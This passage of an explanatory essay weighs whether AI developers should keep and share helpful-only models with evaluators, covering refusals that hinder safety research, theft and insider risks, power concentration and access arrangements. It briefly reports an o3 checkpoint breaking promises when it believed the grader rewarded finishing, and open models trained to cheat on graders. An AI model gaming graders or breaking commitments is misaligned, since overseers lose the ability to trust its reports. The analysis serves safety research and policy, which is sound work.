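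Refusals can also block safety research. *Model access for third-parties* predicts that safeguards will be a minor problem, partly because its author hadn't seen outside safety researchers complain about them. Several then complained in the comments. One wrote that cybersecurity safeguards had been a "huge issue" for work on controlling AI systems. A METR researcher wrote that always being subject to Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for measuring how well models do AI research. A researcher at Forethought, which studies the long-term effects of AI, reported regular blocks on conceptual work that had no apparent connection to cybersecurity.

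These complaints don't all support sharing helpful-only models. Many of the refusals seem to come from filters around the model, which a company can switch off for an approved researcher while keeping the model's harmlessness training. A helpful-only version is more clearly needed when the model itself refuses, as it does in tests of weapons knowledge, or when safety training would hide the behavior a researcher wants to study.

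The post's main concern is the future. It estimates that public models will lag the best internal ones by three to six months, and argues that this lag will matter more if AI progress speeds up. One commenter adds that most good safety researchers will probably work outside the leading company when their work matters most, and that even some of the company's own staff may lose access. The comments also distinguish using a model to speed up research from studying the model itself, where being able to fine-tune it and inspect its internal activity matters more than being able to prompt it.

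Outsiders also find it hard to know how much access others already have. In the same discussion, METR and Apollo staff were asked whether evaluators could speak publicly about special access. A METR researcher said they didn't remember the exact policy, but that some things could probably be shared. One commenter defended secrecy, saying a company might otherwise face requests from everyone else. Another objected that safety groups shouldn't make the companies' arguments for them.

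### Theft, insiders and power

The simplest argument for restricting helpful-only models is that someone could steal one. Stealing an aligned model's weights is dangerous too, because a thief can often remove the refusals, as people have done with Llama. For a thief who can retrain a model, a helpful-only copy may therefore add little beyond convenience. That could change if developers make models whose safety resists later training, because the helpful-only copy would then be the only one a thief could easily misuse.

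The difference is larger when someone steals an outsider's API key. The thief has no weights to retrain, so an aligned model's refusals still offer some protection, while a helpful-only model offers none. A commenter on the access post points out that this makes an organization known to have special access a target. Each new evaluator also adds staff and computers that the developer doesn't control.

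Under the Code, a signatory must protect its models against outside attackers about as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It must also consider insiders, including disgruntled employees, senior managers and AI models themselves. Its measures include encrypting the weights, keeping a register of every copy, and checking at least every six months who can use them. These duties last until the company securely deletes or publishes the weights, so a company that keeps an old helpful-only model must continue to secure it.

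Insiders are a particular problem because a helpful-only model removes a check on people who already have permission to use it. An aligned model may refuse to help an employee sabotage a rival or spy on colleagues, but the employee wouldn't have to trick a helpful-only model into helping.

Similar reasoning applies to people who want to seize political power. They have usually needed many soldiers, officials and engineers to carry out their orders, who can refuse or warn the public. If AI systems could do enough of that work, a small group with a helpful-only model could seize power with far fewer accomplices. The people best placed to do this might be a company's leaders or a government with privileged access, and security against outsiders would not stop them. Current models may not be able to replace that many people, but the danger grows as models become more capable.

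The Code gives concentration of power less weight than the four risks that every signatory must assess, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, concentration of power is only one of the examples that companies draw on when they identify risks.

Concern about power can also be a reason against secrecy. If only a few executives can use an unguarded model, keeping it inside the company concentrates power in their hands. According to the access post, giving the public the same models as insiders would help against this, but a public helpful-only model would also be available to criminals. As a narrower remedy, independent evaluators can test what the model can do, and the company can require several people to approve each use and keep records that no single executive can erase.

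A model without safety training may also cause harm that nobody asked for. The late o3 checkpoint broke most of its promises when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. A developer who lets a model like this act on company systems has to protect those systems from the model as well as from its users.

### Access without handing over the model

Supervised access through an API is the easiest compromise. The company keeps the weights, limits how much an outsider can generate and watches for misuse. But evaluators often don't want the company to see their tests, because it could then train the model to pass them. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI offers not to store data from outside tests if asked. But without records, a company is less likely to notice a stolen API key. A third party could hold encrypted records and open them only after an alarm, which would protect the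 tests and still allow an investigation.

API access also limits what outsiders can study. They can often test for dangerous knowledge with prompts alone, but the reward-seeking experiment required fine-tuning. One commenter expects fine-tuning access to become easier to share, because companies will need systems that stay safe even when they can't fully trust their own employees. Companies could use the same protections when giving access to outside researchers.

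Researchers could also send their code to the company and receive only the results. The Code already allows access on the company's premises or on hardware the company provides. To repeat the honesty experiment, an outside group could write new documents and a new test, have OpenAI run them on the saved checkpoints, and get back the four rates in the table. No harmful text would need to leave the company. But the group would depend on the company's time and computing power, and would find it hard to explore an unexpected result without reading the transcripts. The group would also need some assurance that the company had run the code on the right checkpoint and returned every result.

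OpenAI used a weaker version of this arrangement before it published the weights of gpt-oss. The company fine-tuned the model to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and asked outside assessors to review the methods and results. It chose a review because few outside groups had the infrastructure to repeat the experiments. The assessors' recommendations changed the final procedure. Reviewers can catch a badly designed experiment, but they are less likely than a group repeating it to catch an error in how it was run.

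With removable adapters, the small sets of added weights described earlier, a company could store fewer complete helpful-only models. It would keep the aligned model and a separate adapter that makes it comply with harmful requests. For a square weight matrix with 10,000 rows, an adapter of rank 32 has 640,000 numbers, compared with the matrix's 100 million. A different team could guard this small file and record each time someone attached it. This would help against an insider who can use the aligned model but can't change it, though it would do little against someone with the full weights and the skill to train another adapter.

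An adapter also can't show what a model was like before safety training or how reward-seeking developed. It could make today's o3 follow harmful instructions, but the result would still be a model that had gone through that training.

Researchers can avoid many of these restrictions by using models with public weights. Højmark and colleagues did so for part of their work, with versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. On one choice of coding style, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised the average gap in favor of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15. These increases differ so much in size that a researcher could not predict the figure for o3 from either one.

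An open model with its refusals removed may be good enough for writing ordinary bad answers, but testing what a new frontier model can do requires a helpful-only version of that same model. The Code's security rules exempt any model that is less capable than at least one model with public weights, which also suggests when an old helpful-only model becomes safer to share. Once a more capable open model exists, withholding the old one protects the public much less, because a criminal could start from the open one. Researchers who want to study the old model's training history would still benefit from having it.

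### How the value depends on the signal

Developers have little reason to keep a helpful-only version of a model for alignment training if the alignment signal fades because the model has few failures left. But if the signal fades while failures remain, recent helpful-only checkpoints are worth keeping because they can restore the missing contrast.

If competition renews the signal, the attacker has to improve along with the defender. A helpful-only model from two generations ago would soon be too weak, so the developer would do better to make a new one from each new base model and delete the old one. Old defenders would be worth keeping instead, because they provide a fixed standard for checking whether attacks are getting weaker. These can be ordinary aligned models, which are less dangerous to store than helpful-only ones.

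A helpful-only model is most valuable for training if part of the contrast has to come from another model. Even then, the developer may need its answers more than the model. The developer could delete the model and still use a stored collection of its answers, like the one behind the hate speech adapter. But stored answers won't adjust to a new defender or cover a fault that nobody anticipated. If they include working instructions for a weapon, they need protection too.

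Evaluators need helpful-only models to test for dangerous abilities, even if the alignment signal never fades. They need one for each new frontier model, at least while the company is deciding how to release it, and may need it again after release. Researchers studying the origins of misalignment need checkpoints from throughout training, whether or not those checkpoints would make good attackers or sources of bad answers. A developer can make another helpful-only model later from a saved base model, but it can recover an unsaved checkpoint from the middle of a run only by repeating the run.
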